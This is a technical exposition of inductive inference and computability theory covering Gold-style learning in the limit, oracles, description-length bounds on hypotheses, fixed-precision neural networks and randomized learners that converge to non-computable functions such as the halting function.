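Much of Gold's paper is about languages, which here are sets of strings or numbers, and about learners that see only members of the set. The model reflects how children hear plenty of correct sentences but are rarely told that a sentence is ungrammatical. In a sample game from Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), lecture notes with the same title as Gold's paper, the teacher reveals 6 and the learner guesses the set {6}. When the teacher reveals 18, the learner switches to the multiples of 6, and when the teacher then reveals 14, it switches to the even numbers.

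The class of all finite sets is learnable in this way, because the learner can return the set of examples seen so far, which is right once every member has appeared. But if we add a single infinite set to the class, no learner succeeds. Alves (2021), in *Language learnability in the limit for general metrics*, proves a more general version of this theorem using what is now called a locking sequence, an idea Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum introduced in 1975.

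Suppose a learner succeeds on every finite set and also on the set of all positive integers. Then after some finite sequence of numbers, it returns the set of all positive integers and never changes its hypothesis, whatever numbers follow. If there were no such sequence, we could present 1, then some numbers that make the learner change its hypothesis, then 2, then more that make it change again, and so on. Every positive integer would appear, but the learner would never settle.

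Suppose the locking sequence is 4, 9, 2, and the learner then receives 2 forever. The whole sequence is legitimate data for the finite set {2, 4, 9}, but the learner keeps returning the set of all positive integers.

This proof does not depend on the learner being an algorithm, so a learner with any oracle fails too. All the sets in the class have simple programs, and the learner fails because it lacks information. If it is also told which numbers are not in the set, it can succeed by enumeration. It guesses the set of all positive integers until it is told of a number outside the target, and from then on it guesses the finite set of members it has seen so far.

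In 1980, Dana Angluin gave a necessary and sufficient condition for learning a class of sets from positive examples. Each set L in the class needs a finite "telltale" subset, such that no other set in the class contains the telltale and lies inside L. A computable learner also needs a program that generates the telltales, whereas a non-computable learner needs only that they exist. The class of sets that omit exactly one positive integer satisfies the condition, and the learner can return the set that omits the smallest number not yet seen. Adding the set of all positive integers breaks the condition, because any finite set of positive integers is also contained in a set that omits some larger number.

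### How much an oracle helps

The proof that no computable learner identifies every computable function runs the learner to build a function f that it fails to identify. If the learner uses a halting oracle, f need not be computable, so failing on f doesn't rule out identifying every computable function.

Gold showed that a halting oracle is enough. As Fortnow and colleagues describe it, the learner goes through a list of all programs and returns the first one that halts with the right value on every input seen so far. The oracle tells it whether a program halts on a given input, so it doesn't have to choose between waiting for a program to halt and moving on to the next. Every wrong program gives a wrong value or fails to halt on some input, and the learner discards it once it has seen that input. It therefore settles on the first correct program in the list.

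This learner is not computable, but it succeeds only on computable functions. The table learner is computable, but its pointwise limit is non-computable whenever the data are. So we cannot infer whether a learner's limit is computable from whether the learner is.

The learner keeps consulting the oracle forever, even after finding the right program, because it has to check each new input. Fortnow and colleagues prove that it cannot avoid this, because a learner that asks the halting oracle only finitely many questions about each function learns no more than a computable learner. The computable learner can replace the oracle's answers with guesses, as in the proof of Shoenfield's lemma. A stronger oracle, which decides whether a program halts on every input, lets the learner succeed with finitely many questions, since it can skip every program that fails the test.

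No oracle lets a learner identify every computable function if the learner may ask at most m questions, for a fixed m. If one did, a finite team of computable learners could do the same without the oracle. There are at most 2ᵐ possible sequences of answers, so 2ᵐ learners could each assume one of them, and at least one would succeed on each function. Smith proved that no finite team of computable learners can do this.

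A learner doesn't need the full power of the halting oracle to EX-learn every computable function. Adleman and Blum (1991), in *Inductive inference and unsolvability*, proved that learning all computable functions is exactly as hard as deciding in the limit whether a program halts on every input. The argument about E(q) showed that an ordinary guessing procedure cannot decide this. Logicians call an oracle "high" if a guessing procedure that uses it can decide this in the limit. The oracles that let a learner EX-learn every computable function are exactly the high ones, and some of them are strictly weaker than the halting oracle.

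The logician Donald Martin showed that an oracle is high exactly when a machine using it can compute a function h that exceeds every computable function at all but finitely many inputs. This makes it easier to see why high oracles work. The learner goes through pairs of a program i and a number k. It rejects a pair if program i fails to return the right value at some input x within h(x) + k steps, and it returns the program in the first pair it has not rejected.

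If program i computes f, its running time is a computable function, so h exceeds it at all but finitely many inputs. A large enough k covers those exceptions, so that pair survives forever. Conversely, any pair that survives forever contains a program that gives the right value everywhere. The learner therefore settles on a correct program, and it uses the oracle only to limit how long it waits for a program's output.

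BC is less demanding. Fortnow and colleagues construct a "low" oracle that suffices for BC-learning all computable functions. Low means roughly that the halting problem for machines with access to the oracle is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. The paper leaves open which oracles suffice for BC in general.

### Allowing finitely many errors

Leo Harrington proved that a single computable learner can handle every computable function f if its programs may make mistakes. From some stage on, each program it outputs agrees with f at all but finitely many inputs. The number of errors has no fixed limit and can grow as the programs change.

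Fortnow and colleagues give a short proof that starts from the learner with the halting oracle. After n values, the computable learner returns a program P. On input s, P simulates the oracle learner on those n values, but answers each question about whether a program halts by checking whether it halts within s steps. The simulation outputs the index of a program, which P then runs on s.

As in the proof of Shoenfield's lemma, the substitute answers are all correct for every large enough input s, so P then runs the program that the oracle learner would have returned. When n is large enough, that program computes f, so P can give a wrong value or run forever on only finitely many inputs.

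P may be wrong in places, but f must still be computable because a table could correct P's finitely many errors. The learner cannot supply this table because it does not know where the errors are.

### Learning approximations to the halting function

In 1975, the Blums described a learnable class made up of computable approximations to the halting function. Each is defined from a program e that halts on every input and whose running time never decreases from one input to the next. The approximation is 1 at x if D(x), the program that runs program x on input x, stops within the time e takes on x, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute this by running e on x, counting the steps, and then running D(x) for that many steps.

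Suppose that D(1), D(2) and D(3) stop after 3, 12 and 200 steps, and that D(4) and D(5) never stop. If e takes 10x steps on input x, the approximation begins 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and is wrong about D(3). If e takes 100x steps, it begins 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which is correct. An approximation never gives 1 for a program that runs forever, but each one gives 0 for infinitely many programs that stop.

Stephan and Zeugmann, in *On the Uniform Learnability of Approximations to Non-Recursive Functions*, give an explicit learner for classes of this kind. It goes through the programs e and returns the approximation based on the first one it has not rejected. It rejects e if the approximation gives a value that contradicts the data. It also rejects e if the data have a 0 at x but D(x) stops while e is still running on x, because the value should then have been 1. It rejects e as well if e turns out to take longer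 on x than on x + 1.

The difficult case is a program e that runs forever on some input z, so that its approximation gives no value there to contradict the data. If e halts on some later input, the third test eventually catches it. If e runs forever on every input from z on, the second test catches it at some x after z for which D(x) halts but the data have a 0. Such an x must exist, because otherwise the target would agree with the halting function from z on, and a program could compute the halting function from the target and a finite table. That is impossible because the halting function is not computable, so the learner succeeds.

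If we feed this learner the halting values D(1), D(2), D(3), ... instead of an approximation, the second test never rejects anything, because every 0 in the data now belongs to a program that runs forever. The learner settles on a program that gives correct answers on finitely many inputs, or none, and runs forever on all the others. Settling on a program therefore doesn't show that the program is correct.

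The Blums proved that their class is reliably learnable, which means that the learner also never settles on a wrong program for any computable function, inside the class or not. They left open whether a computable list covers the class. Stephan and Zeugmann proved that none does, so identification by enumeration from such a list cannot learn it. They also proved that without the condition on running times, when e may be any program that halts on every input, the class is not even BC-learnable.

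Stephan and Zeugmann used the Blums' class to criticise a test for artificial examples. The learner for the self-describing functions only copies a program out of the data, which looks like cheating. To exclude such tricks, Bārzdiņš suggested considering classes that remain learnable under computable transformations of their functions. The Blums' class contains no hidden programs but still fails this test, so Stephan and Zeugmann conclude that the test is stricter than its inventors intended.

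### Time limits supplied with the data

A learner without an oracle can succeed on every computable function if the data include rough bounds on running time. Papazov and Flammarion study a learner that receives, with each input x and value f(x), a rough upper bound on the number of steps the target machine took to compute f(x). The bound may be too small by a constant factor unknown to the learner. One of their examples is a robot that types inputs into a terminal and times the answers with its own clock.

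The learner can use the same idea as the learner with a high oracle. It goes through pairs of a program and a constant c, and rejects a pair if the program does not produce the right value within c times the given bound. A correct program with a large enough c is never rejected, and any pair that is never rejected contains a program that is right on all the data. Papazov and Flammarion prove that this kind of search works for every function that a Turing machine computes, including functions undefined at some inputs. The data may come from only part of the domain, in which case the program has to be right only there.

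If the data come from some other physical device, the proof must also assume a loose form of the extended Church–Turing thesis, namely that a Turing machine can simulate any such device with a slowdown bounded by some fixed computable function.

A learner can succeed from inputs and outputs alone if it knows in advance what kind of time limit applies. To learn the functions computable in polynomial time, for example, it can reject any program that takes more than c × nᶜ steps on an input of length n, trying larger and larger values of c. The same method works for exponential time and for any other family of time limits that a program can compute. Gold's negative result therefore depends on the class including functions with no common kind of time limit.

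These learners are computable but too slow to be practical. They search for the smallest machine that fits, and the number of machines grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. A machine with 10 states and 2 tape symbols needs a rule for each of the 20 combinations of state and symbol. There are 60 possible rules for each combination, so there are 60²⁰, or about 4 × 10³⁵, such machines.

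Papazov and Flammarion also consider a learner that sees every symbol the target machine reads and writes and every movement along the tape, but not the machine's internal states. They ask how many examples such a learner needs if a helpful teacher chooses them. Even for functions computable in time proportional to the length of the input, no learner can guarantee success from examples whose total length is at most polynomial in the number of the machine's states. No program can compute, from a description of the target machine, a set of examples guaranteed to be enough.

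## The finite-description argument and where it fails

A learner that succeeds in Gold's sense ends up with correct programs, so its limit is computable. It can seem obvious that the same holds for every learner, by the following argument:

1. Every hypothesis is a finite object.
2. A finite object that fixes a function is a program for that function.
3. The limit is one of the hypotheses.

The premises imply that the limit is computable. But the halting guesses converge to a non-computable function, so at least one premise must be false.

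The premise that each hypothesis has a finite description is the safest of the three. It holds for programs, tables and neural networks whose weights have finitely many digits, and fails only for idealised learners whose weights are arbitrary real numbers. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) argues from a similar premise that AI systems are computable functions, because they are compositions of functions written in programming languages. This is correct for any single system, but it does not settle whether an infinite sequence of systems converges to a computable function.

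### Fixing a function without computing it

The halting guesses come from a short rule that runs program i for s steps and answers 1 if it has stopped and 0 if it has not. This rule determines the halting function, because the guesses have exactly one limit as s grows. But it is not a program for the halting function, since it does not specify which s to use for a given i, and no computable rule for choosing s always works. A finite description can therefore determine a function without being a program for it.

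The false premise also circulates as a slogan, that "uncomputable" means "not finitely describable". Whether the slogan is true depends on what counts as a description. *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2008) explains why mathematicians could not count every phrase that picks out an object as a description. One such phrase defines the alphabetically first binary string that has no description shorter than 1,000 bits. In the paper's wording, this definition takes 106 characters, or 742 bits in a standard 7-bit code, so the string does have a description shorter than 1,000 bits. Bertrand Russell credited this paradox to G. G. Berry.

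Kolmogorov avoided the paradox by replacing "description" with "program". With that change, the slogan means only that a function without a program has no program, which is trivially true.

"Finite description" can also be defined more broadly and just as exactly. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber calls a bit sequence formally describable if some finite program, which may run forever, prints it while revising each bit at most finitely often. He imagines a universe whose apparently random events follow the halting function, with the nth event depending on whether the nth program halts. This universe's whole history has a finite description in his sense, but no program can print it without revising earlier bits.

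The function that gives 1 for programs that halt on every input and 0 for all others has a finite definition, but it is not limit-computable, so Schmidhuber's programs cannot print it. Since there are only countably many finite texts, almost all functions have no finite description in any fixed language. A function with no finite description must be non-computable, but many non-computable functions do have finite descriptions.

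Learning theorists have also studied learners whose hypotheses are guessing procedures instead of ordinary programs. In *On Learning Limiting Programs*, Case, Jain and Sharma (1992) showed that learners can succeed on more classes if each hypothesis may use more nested limits. Such a learner can settle on a single finite text that defines a non-computable function. For example, a learner could ignore its data and always return the one-line rule above, which defines the halting function.

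We can rule this out by requiring each hypothesis to be a program that halts with an answer on every input. Every hypothesis is then computable, and the argument depends on whether the limit is also a hypothesis.

### Limits that are not hypotheses

Under EX and BC, every hypothesis from some stage on computes the limit. Under pointwise convergence, there may be no hypothesis that computes it. For example, the halting guesses never agree with the halting function on every program at once, and the table learner never returns the squares function.

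The argument fails because a property shared by every member of a sequence need not hold for its limit. The sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on are all finite, but their limit, the set of all positive integers, is infinite. Similarly, every function in a sequence can have a program that computes it even though the limit has none.

The learner is a finite program, but that program does not always describe the limit. If the learner receives no data, as with the halting guesses, its program describes the limit, but only by producing guesses that converge to it. If the data come from outside, as with the table learner, the program alone does not determine the limit.

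### A bound on description length

The argument becomes correct if we replace the claim that the limit is one of the hypotheses with a bound on their description lengths. Suppose that the computable functions h₁, h₂, h₃, … converge pointwise to f, and that each has description length at most some fixed number B. Then from some stage on every hypothesis equals f, so f is computable.

Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff note that there are 2ᴮ⁺¹ − 1 binary programs of at most B bits. At most that many different functions can therefore appear in the sequence, so at least one must appear infinitely often.

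Let h be a function that appears infinitely often among the hypotheses, and let x be any input. From some stage on, every hypothesis has the value f(x) at x. Since h appears again after that stage, h(x) = f(x). This holds for every x, so h is f. Every function other than f therefore appears only finitely often. There are finitely many such functions, so from some stage on, every hypothesis is f.

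For example, suppose a learner only ever returns functions from the list f₁ to f₄, which are "always 1", "always 0", "1 on odd numbers" and "1 on squares", and its hypotheses converge pointwise to "1 on squares". Once its answers at 1 settle on 1, it can no longer return "always 0". Once its answers at 2 settle on 0, it can no longer return "always 1". Once its answers at 3 settle on 0, it can no longer return "1 on odd numbers", so only "1 on squares" is left. With a larger bound, there are more functions to exclude, but finitely many inputs are always enough.

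The proof makes no assumption about the learner or the data, so the learner may consult an oracle and the data may come from coin tosses. We also don't need to know B or the stage at which the last wrong function disappears, and the proof gives no method for finding either.

The learner may keep changing its program forever, because the bound applies to the functions its programs compute, not to the programs themselves. For example, it could alternate between two programs for the squares function. So the theorem guarantees BC success but not EX success.

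The bound only needs to hold at infinitely many stages, because the hypotheses at those stages also converge to f and we can apply the theorem to them alone. So if f is not computable, any given bound holds at only finitely many stages, which means the description lengths go to infinity.

The proof uses only the fact that there are finitely many short texts, so it also works when the hypotheses are guessing procedures or oracle programs of bounded length. The limit is still one of the hypotheses, but it may be non-computable, as with the learner that always returns the one-line rule.

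### Growing descriptions with a computable limit

The converse of the theorem is false, because description lengths can go to infinity while the limit is computable. The table learner on the squares function is an example. After a million values, a program for its hypothesis needs only a fixed part that recognises squares and the number of squares seen so far, 1,000, which takes about 10 bits. The hypothesis changes at every new square and never returns to an earlier version. Only finitely many functions have descriptions below any given length, so the description lengths go to infinity, but very slowly.

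The description lengths of the hypotheses can also grow as fast as we like. Suppose that the nth hypothesis agrees with the squares function up to n, gives the results of 2ⁿ coin tosses on the next 2ⁿ inputs, and is 0 after that. These hypotheses converge pointwise to the squares function, because the nth is correct on every input up to n. Yet the twentieth almost certainly takes about a million bits to describe.

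Measuring description lengths would not answer the question in practice either. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) estimates a function's description length by considering only programs that run within given time and memory limits. Raising the limits lowers the estimate towards the true value, so every estimate is an upper bound. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) proves that no computable rate of convergence holds for such estimates across all strings.

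The theorem needs only an upper bound, so a proof that the estimates stay below some number would guarantee a computable limit. Showing that description lengths go to infinity is harder. We know that they do for the halting guesses, because the limit is not computable. But no program can compute a lower bound for each stage that also grows beyond every number, for the same reason that no program can compute description lengths.

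### How fast descriptions grow

When one program generates all the hypotheses without receiving data, we can describe the hypothesis at stage s by giving that program and the number s. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff show that a number s has a description of at most log₂ s bits plus a constant, and that applying a computable function to s adds at most another constant to the length. So the hypothesis at stage s has a description of at most log₂ s bits plus a constant. For the halting guesses, the bound is about 10 bits at stage 1,000 and 30 bits at stage one billion, plus the constant.

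Description lengths can grow even more slowly. A procedure that keeps each halting guess for twice as many stages as the previous one converges to the same function, but by stage one billion it has reached only about the thirtieth guess, and the number 30 takes 5 bits to write. So convergence to a non-computable function requires unbounded description lengths, but they need not grow at any particular speed.

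Learners that memorise data can need much longer descriptions. Suppose a learner has to reproduce n labels, each 0 or 1, chosen by coin tosses. A table that stores the labels and answers 0 for all other inputs takes about n bits, and almost no sequence of labels has a much shorter description.

The halting function is also non-computable, but its labels take far fewer bits to store. We can work out which of the first n programs halt if we know only how many do, and that number takes about log₂ n bits. Kummer's *Kolmogorov Complexity and Instance Complexity of Recursively Enumerable Sets* attributes this bound to Bārzdiņš for the case where n is known. If the description must also include n, 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant are enough.

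| Source of the labels | Description length of the first n labels, apart from a constant | For a million labels |
|---|---|---|
| A program | At most log₂ n | 20 bits |
| The halting function | At most 2 log₂ n | 40 bits |
| Coin tosses | Almost always about n | 1,000,000 bits |

The 40 bits determine the answers for a million programs, but recovering those answers requires waiting until the last program that will halt has halted. No computable function of n bounds how long that takes.

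The gap between the first two rows of the table can be extremely small. Chaitin proved that if the first n labels never need more than log₂ n bits plus a constant, then the labels are computable. Let r be any computable function that never decreases and eventually exceeds every number, however slowly. Kummer shows that for some non-computable sets whose members a program can list, the first n labels need at most log₂ n + r(n) bits plus a constant. For other such sets, they need about 2 log₂ n bits at infinitely many n, so the general bound cannot be improved.

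Labels can be as hard to compress as coin tosses even when a program generates guesses that converge to them. Chaitin's number Ω is the probability that a universal computer halts when coin tosses determine its program. Schmidhuber notes that an ordinary program needs about n bits to print the first n binary digits of Ω, whereas a program that may revise its output needs only a number of bits proportional to log n. A procedure without data can converge to Ω's digits, but its hypothesis at stage s can be described in at most about log₂ s bits. So, apart from small corrections, it cannot get the first n digits correct before stage 2ⁿ, and it actually needs far longer.

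### Networks with a fixed size and precision

A neural network with a fixed number of weights and a fixed number of bits per weight has a bounded description length, because it can be described by its weights and a program that runs the network, which is the same for all values of the weights. The image classifier ResNet-50, for example, has 25 million weights (Zhao, 2026, *Why Code, Why Now*). At 32 bits each, they take up 800 million bits, or 100 megabytes, so there are finitely many versions of ResNet-50 with different weights, at most 2 to the power of 800 million.

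The theorem therefore applies to any endless training run with this architecture and precision. Either the network eventually settles on one function, or there is some input for which its answer never stops changing. Any function it settles on can be described in at most about 100 megabytes. This is true whatever the training data are, and even if the training method uses random numbers or an oracle. It is also true of recurrent networks of fixed size and precision, which read texts of any length one symbol at a time.

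Suppose that ordinary deterministic training goes through a fixed set of examples repeatedly in the same order, and that the weights and the other numbers the program stores between steps have fixed size and precision. Then the weights, the other stored numbers and the current position in the data can form only finitely many combinations. Some combination must eventually recur, and from then on training repeats the same cycle. The network's answers converge at every input only if all the networks in the cycle compute the same function.

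Fixing the number of digits after the decimal point still leaves infinitely many possible weights, because the weights can grow without limit. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, study this kind of precision by treating the weights as whole numbers of any size. They prove that, for any fixed architecture with a computable activation function (the function applied to the sum each neuron computes), an algorithm can take a finite set of examples from one such network and return a network of the same kind that agrees with all of them.

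With a suitable activation function, a network with a single whole-number weight can converge to a non-computable function. Let σ(k) be the kth digit of the sequence made by joining all finite strings of 0s and 1s end to end, shorter ones first (0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on). This function is easy to compute. Suppose the network has one neuron, which returns σ(x + b) for the input x, and the whole number b is its only adjustable weight.

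Any finite table of labels appears somewhere in the sequence, so some value of b makes the network reproduce it. The first three values of the squares function are 1, 0, 0, and the string 100 begins at the 23rd digit, so b = 22 gives the right answers at 1, 2 and 3. As more values of the squares function arrive, the learner can set b to 1, 6, 22, 70, 188 and so on. If the learner receives the values of the halting function instead, the network converges pointwise to that function. The architecture never changes, but b needs about n bits to store n labels.

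This activation function is artificial. The common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. With ReLU, a fixed architecture and a single whole-number input, the graph of the network's output has a bounded number of straight pieces. If the output at each whole number eventually stops changing, the limit also has a bounded number of straight pieces, so it is computable even if the weights grow without bound. A non-computable limit requires unbounded descriptions, but whether they make one possible depends on the form of the hypotheses.

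### Bounded inputs and growing models

A maximum input length rules out non-computable functions for a different reason, since a finite lookup table can then hold every answer. Boche and colleagues apply this to classifiers on a bounded set of whole-number inputs, such as digital images. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols and a maximum input of 1,000 symbols accepts roughly 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different inputs. Because that number is finite, the function that training converges to is computable even if the weights have unlimited precision.

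In an endless series of models, each larger than the last and able to read longer inputs, every model is computable, but neither bound applies to the series as a whole. If the first model has a billion 16-bit weights, they hold 16 billion bits, so with its architecture fixed the model cannot match more than 16 billion coin-toss labels except by luck. If each later model has twice as many weights as the one before, this limit reaches about 16 trillion labels after ten doublings and keeps growing without bound. Description length therefore does not prevent the series from converging to a non-computable function.

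Such a series could, for instance, keep getting better at predicting whether programs halt. Zhao reports that automated tools decided termination for all 2,057 benchmark programs in a 2025 software-verification competition, and that large language models reached comparable accuracy on the same benchmarks. These are the kinds of programs people write, with regular loops and predictable recursion. Like the halting guesses at any one stage, any single model must still fail on infinitely many other programs, but a growing series could eventually correct each mistake.

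Growth alone does not make the limit non-computable. The larger models might all compute the same function as a small one, or use their extra weights to store more values of a function that has a short program. If one program generates the whole series, including any training data, the limit is limit-computable by definition, but it need not be if the data come from outside the program.

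## When the data or the learner's random choices are not computable

Data from outside the program can contain information that no program could generate. Statisticians usually model such data as examples drawn at random and judge a learner by how often it errs on a new example. A learner can have a very low error rate even when no program computes the function that labels the examples.

### A memorising learner with halting labels

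Suppose each example is a randomly drawn program and its value under the halting function. Program 1 is drawn with probability 1/2, program 2 with probability 1/4, program 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. As before, the table learner stores the examples and answers 0 for all other programs, but the examples now arrive in random order and with repeats.

This learner can err only on programs it has not seen. Program k is missing from the first n examples with probability (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ⁿ, and the next example is program k with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the expected error is at most the sum over all k of 1/2ᵏ × (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ⁿ. Replacing the sum by an integral gives 1/((n + 1) ln 2), which is within 0.1% of the sum for n ≥ 10 and is about 1.44/n for large n.

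| Examples | Expected error, at most about | Different programs seen, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000014 | 20 |

After a million examples, the learner errs about once in a million draws, but it has learned the halting behaviour of only about twenty programs. The error is small because the other programs rarely come up. A fixed table for the first twenty programs would do about as well, so a low error never requires a non-computable hypothesis.

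But with probability 1 every program eventually appears in the data, so the hypotheses converge pointwise to the halting function, which is not computable. Any learner whose error goes to zero under this distribution must have the same limit. Once the error is below 1/2ᵏ, the hypothesis must be right about program k, because a mistake there would by itself add 1/2ᵏ to the error.

The error bound is the same whatever the labels are. When the limit is non-computable, that is because the labels are. Davis made the same objection to proposals for hypercomputers, whose non-computable outputs came from non-computable inputs.

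### Methods that work for every distribution

The memorising learner needs repeated inputs and correct labels. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, a learner that keeps the first label it sees for each program stores a wrong one 10% of the time. Its average error on fresh examples then tends to 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible rule.

The nearest-neighbour method handles both problems. It labels a new input by majority vote among the closest stored examples. A method is consistent for a distribution if its error tends to the lowest that any rule could achieve, and universally consistent if this holds for every distribution. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) distinguishes a weak form, in which the average error converges, from a strong form, in which the error converges with probability 1.

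Stone (1977), in *Consistent Nonparametric Regression*, gave conditions for consistency and constructed nearest-neighbour methods that satisfy them. Devroye and Gyorfi (1994), in *On the strong universal consistency of nearest neighbor regression function estimates*, credit Stone with first pointing out that such methods can work for all distributions. The number of neighbours that vote must grow without bound, while their share of the examples must shrink to zero. With a million examples, for instance, a thousand could vote. Stone's theorem concerned inputs described by finitely many real numbers, and Pestov (2020) showed that a similar proof works in a wider class of spaces.

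The result holds for every distribution, including the one with halting labels. With program k placed at the point k on a line, the method labels a program by a vote of the nearest thousand of a million examples. Program 10 appears about 977 times, so its copies outvote the other examples, and the method is right about the first ten programs. The memorising learner would get about twenty programs right, but nearest neighbours would still be right about these ten if a tenth of the labels were wrong. As the number of examples grows, the error falls to the minimum and the hypotheses converge to the halting function.

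These theorems don't mention computability, and Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, observes that purely statistical learning theory ignores it. They also provide no way to tell when the error has become small. Soloveichik provides one by assuming that the target is computable. His learner runs all programs in parallel and stops at the first to label enough examples correctly, requiring more examples for programs further down the list. For 99% confidence that the error is at most 1%, the first program must label 511 examples correctly and the millionth 3,274. The search ends if the target is computable, because some program computes it and eventually passes this test. Otherwise, no program is guaranteed to pass.

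### How far the limit can go beyond the data

A computable learner's limit can be harder to compute than its data, but by at most one Turing jump. Suppose the learner receives an infinite data sequence d, and its hypotheses are all programs that halt on every input and converge pointwise to f. A program that can look up entries of d can then compute the output of the stage-s hypothesis on x.

The proof of Shoenfield's limit lemma still applies if the oracle decides which programs with access to d halt. Logicians call this the halting problem relative to d. To check whether the answer at stage s is final, the machine queries the oracle about a program that uses d to compute later hypotheses and halts if one gives a different answer. So f is computable with this oracle. The other half of the lemma gives the converse: for every function computable with this oracle, some computable learner that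 receives d converges to it.

If d is computable, a program can generate its entries instead of looking them up, so the oracle only has to solve the ordinary halting problem. A learner given computable data can therefore converge only to limit-computable functions. It can converge to the halting function by ignoring the data and returning the halting guesses, but not to the function that gives 1 exactly to the programs that halt on every input.

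If the data are the values of the halting function, which is 1 for programs that halt and 0 for programs that don't, a learner can converge to the function that is 1 for programs that halt on every input and 0 for all others. For each program i and input n, let R(i, n) be the program that runs i on n. The learner's hypothesis gives 1 for program i unless the data so far contain a 0 for one of the programs R(i, 1), R(i, 2), R(i, 3) and so on. If i runs forever on some input n, the 0 for R(i, n) eventually arrives, and the answer changes to 0 permanently. If i halts on every input, no such 0 exists and the answer is always 1. A machine with a halting oracle cannot compute this limit function, even though the oracle supplies the same values as the data.

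Random sampling complicates the bound because the order of the examples is almost certainly non-computable, even when a program computes every label. We therefore need to ask what randomness alone can add.

### Coin tosses

A learner can ignore its data and fill in its table by tossing a coin for each number in turn. Its hypotheses then converge pointwise, since it never changes an entry. Any particular function agrees with the first n tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the limit is that function with probability zero. Only countably many functions are computable, and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, so the limit is non-computable with probability 1.

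This does not let anyone compute a non-computable function of their choice. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a coin-tossing machine prints one particular infinite sequence with positive probability, that sequence is computable. So no such machine has even a one-in-a-billion chance of printing all the values of the halting function.

*Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short proof. Suppose a machine prints the squares function with probability 0.3 and otherwise prints coin tosses. Its first value is correct with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65. Its first two values are both correct with probability 0.475, and its first three are all correct with probability about 0.39.

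We can now choose a threshold r with r < 0.3 < 2r, such as 0.2. For any n of at least 3, the first n values of the output are all correct with probability less than 0.4, so the two ways to extend the correct values by one cannot both have a probability above 0.2. The correct extension always has a probability of at least 0.3. A program can therefore store the first three correct values and extend them one at a time, each time running the machine on more and more possible sequences of tosses until one extension passes 0.2. The proof works for any machine and any positive probability, though there may be no program that finds the threshold and the starting values.

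The same holds if the machine receives endless random bits as an oracle. Hölzl and Porter (2019), in *Degrees of Randomized Computability*, credit Gerald Sacks (1963) with the theorem that any sequence computable from a positive proportion of all oracles is computable without an oracle.

Randomness helps when many different outputs are acceptable. A string of n bits is hard if its description length is more than n/2. No program can list infinitely many hard strings, because a slightly longer program could then pick out and print a very long one, giving that string a short description. But a machine can toss n coins for each n from 20 upwards and print the results. There are fewer than 2ⁿᐟ²⁺¹ programs of at most n/2 bits, so the string of length n fails to be hard with probability less than 2¹⁻ⁿᐟ². These probabilities add up to less than 1%, so the chance that every printed string is hard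 is more than 99%. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) credits Bārzdiņš with a theorem of this kind.

Coin flips can also produce a function that no computable function bounds. Rumyantsev and Shen explain Péter Gács's method for this using the example of a shop that may sell bad fireworks. A customer wants either to catch the shop selling a bad firework or to go home with a good one, but testing a firework destroys it. She picks a random number k from 0 to 99, tests k fireworks, and takes the next one home untested. She fails only if the firework she takes home is the first bad one, which has a probability of at most 1%.

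The values of a program that might run forever correspond to the fireworks. To build a function g that exceeds the program's value at some input, the machine tests values by running the program while filling in zeros for g. To take a value home, it waits for the program to finish and then sets g at that input to one more than the program's value. The machine gets stuck only if it waits for a value that never comes. By treating all programs in parallel, with smaller and smaller chances of failure, it produces with high probability a function that no computable function bounds.

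### Coin tosses and revised answers

A learner's hypotheses are provisional, so the machine should also be allowed to revise its answers. Freivalds studied coin-tossing machines of this kind in *Functions computable in the limit by probabilistic machines* (1975). The theorem about particular sequences has a counterpart for these machines. If the machine's answers settle on a particular function f with positive probability, then f is limit-computable.

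The proof is the one above with a halting oracle added. For any string w and stage s, take the probability that the machine's first few answers spell w at every stage from s onwards. A program can approximate this probability from above by checking more and more stages. With the oracle, a machine can check whether the approximations ever drop below a given number, and so calculate the probability to any accuracy. As s grows, these probabilities rise to the probability that the answers settle on w, and the oracle machine can follow the branch that stays above the threshold.

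If a learner receives random examples from a program that tosses coins, the program and the learner together form one coin-tossing machine. Any particular function that the hypotheses converge to with positive probability is then limit-computable. This result does not apply to examples labeled by whether programs halt, because a program that supplied those labels would compute the halting function, which no coin-tossing program can do with positive probability.

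Rumyantsev and Shen add a condition that resembles a computable rate of convergence. Suppose a program can compute, for each answer and each small probability δ, a number of steps after which the chance of another change is below δ. Then the probabilities of all outputs are computable, so any particular function the machine settles on with positive probability is computable, not just limit-computable.

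Without the condition, the probabilities can be non-computable even when every possible output is trivial. Suppose a machine prints only 1s while using coin tosses to generate the binary digits of a number u between 0 and 1. It also approximates Chaitin's number Ω from below, and if an approximation ever exceeds u, it changes every 1 to 0. The machine settles on all 0s with probability Ω, which is not computable, and on all 1s otherwise.

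Coin tosses also extend what a learner can identify in Gold's sense. Pitt proved in *Characterization of Probabilistic Inference* (1984) that lowering the required probability of success from 1/n to 1/(n + 1) always makes more classes learnable, under both EX and BC. This is plausible because a learner can pick one member of a team of n + 1 learners at random. Like any EX or BC learner, a randomized learner succeeds only on computable functions.

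### Learning probabilities from samples

A learner may also estimate the probabilities behind its data. If a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, the learner can return the fraction of heads so far. By the strong law of large numbers, this fraction converges to p with probability 1, whatever p is. *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2013) points out that the same holds for any distribution over whole numbers, computable or not.

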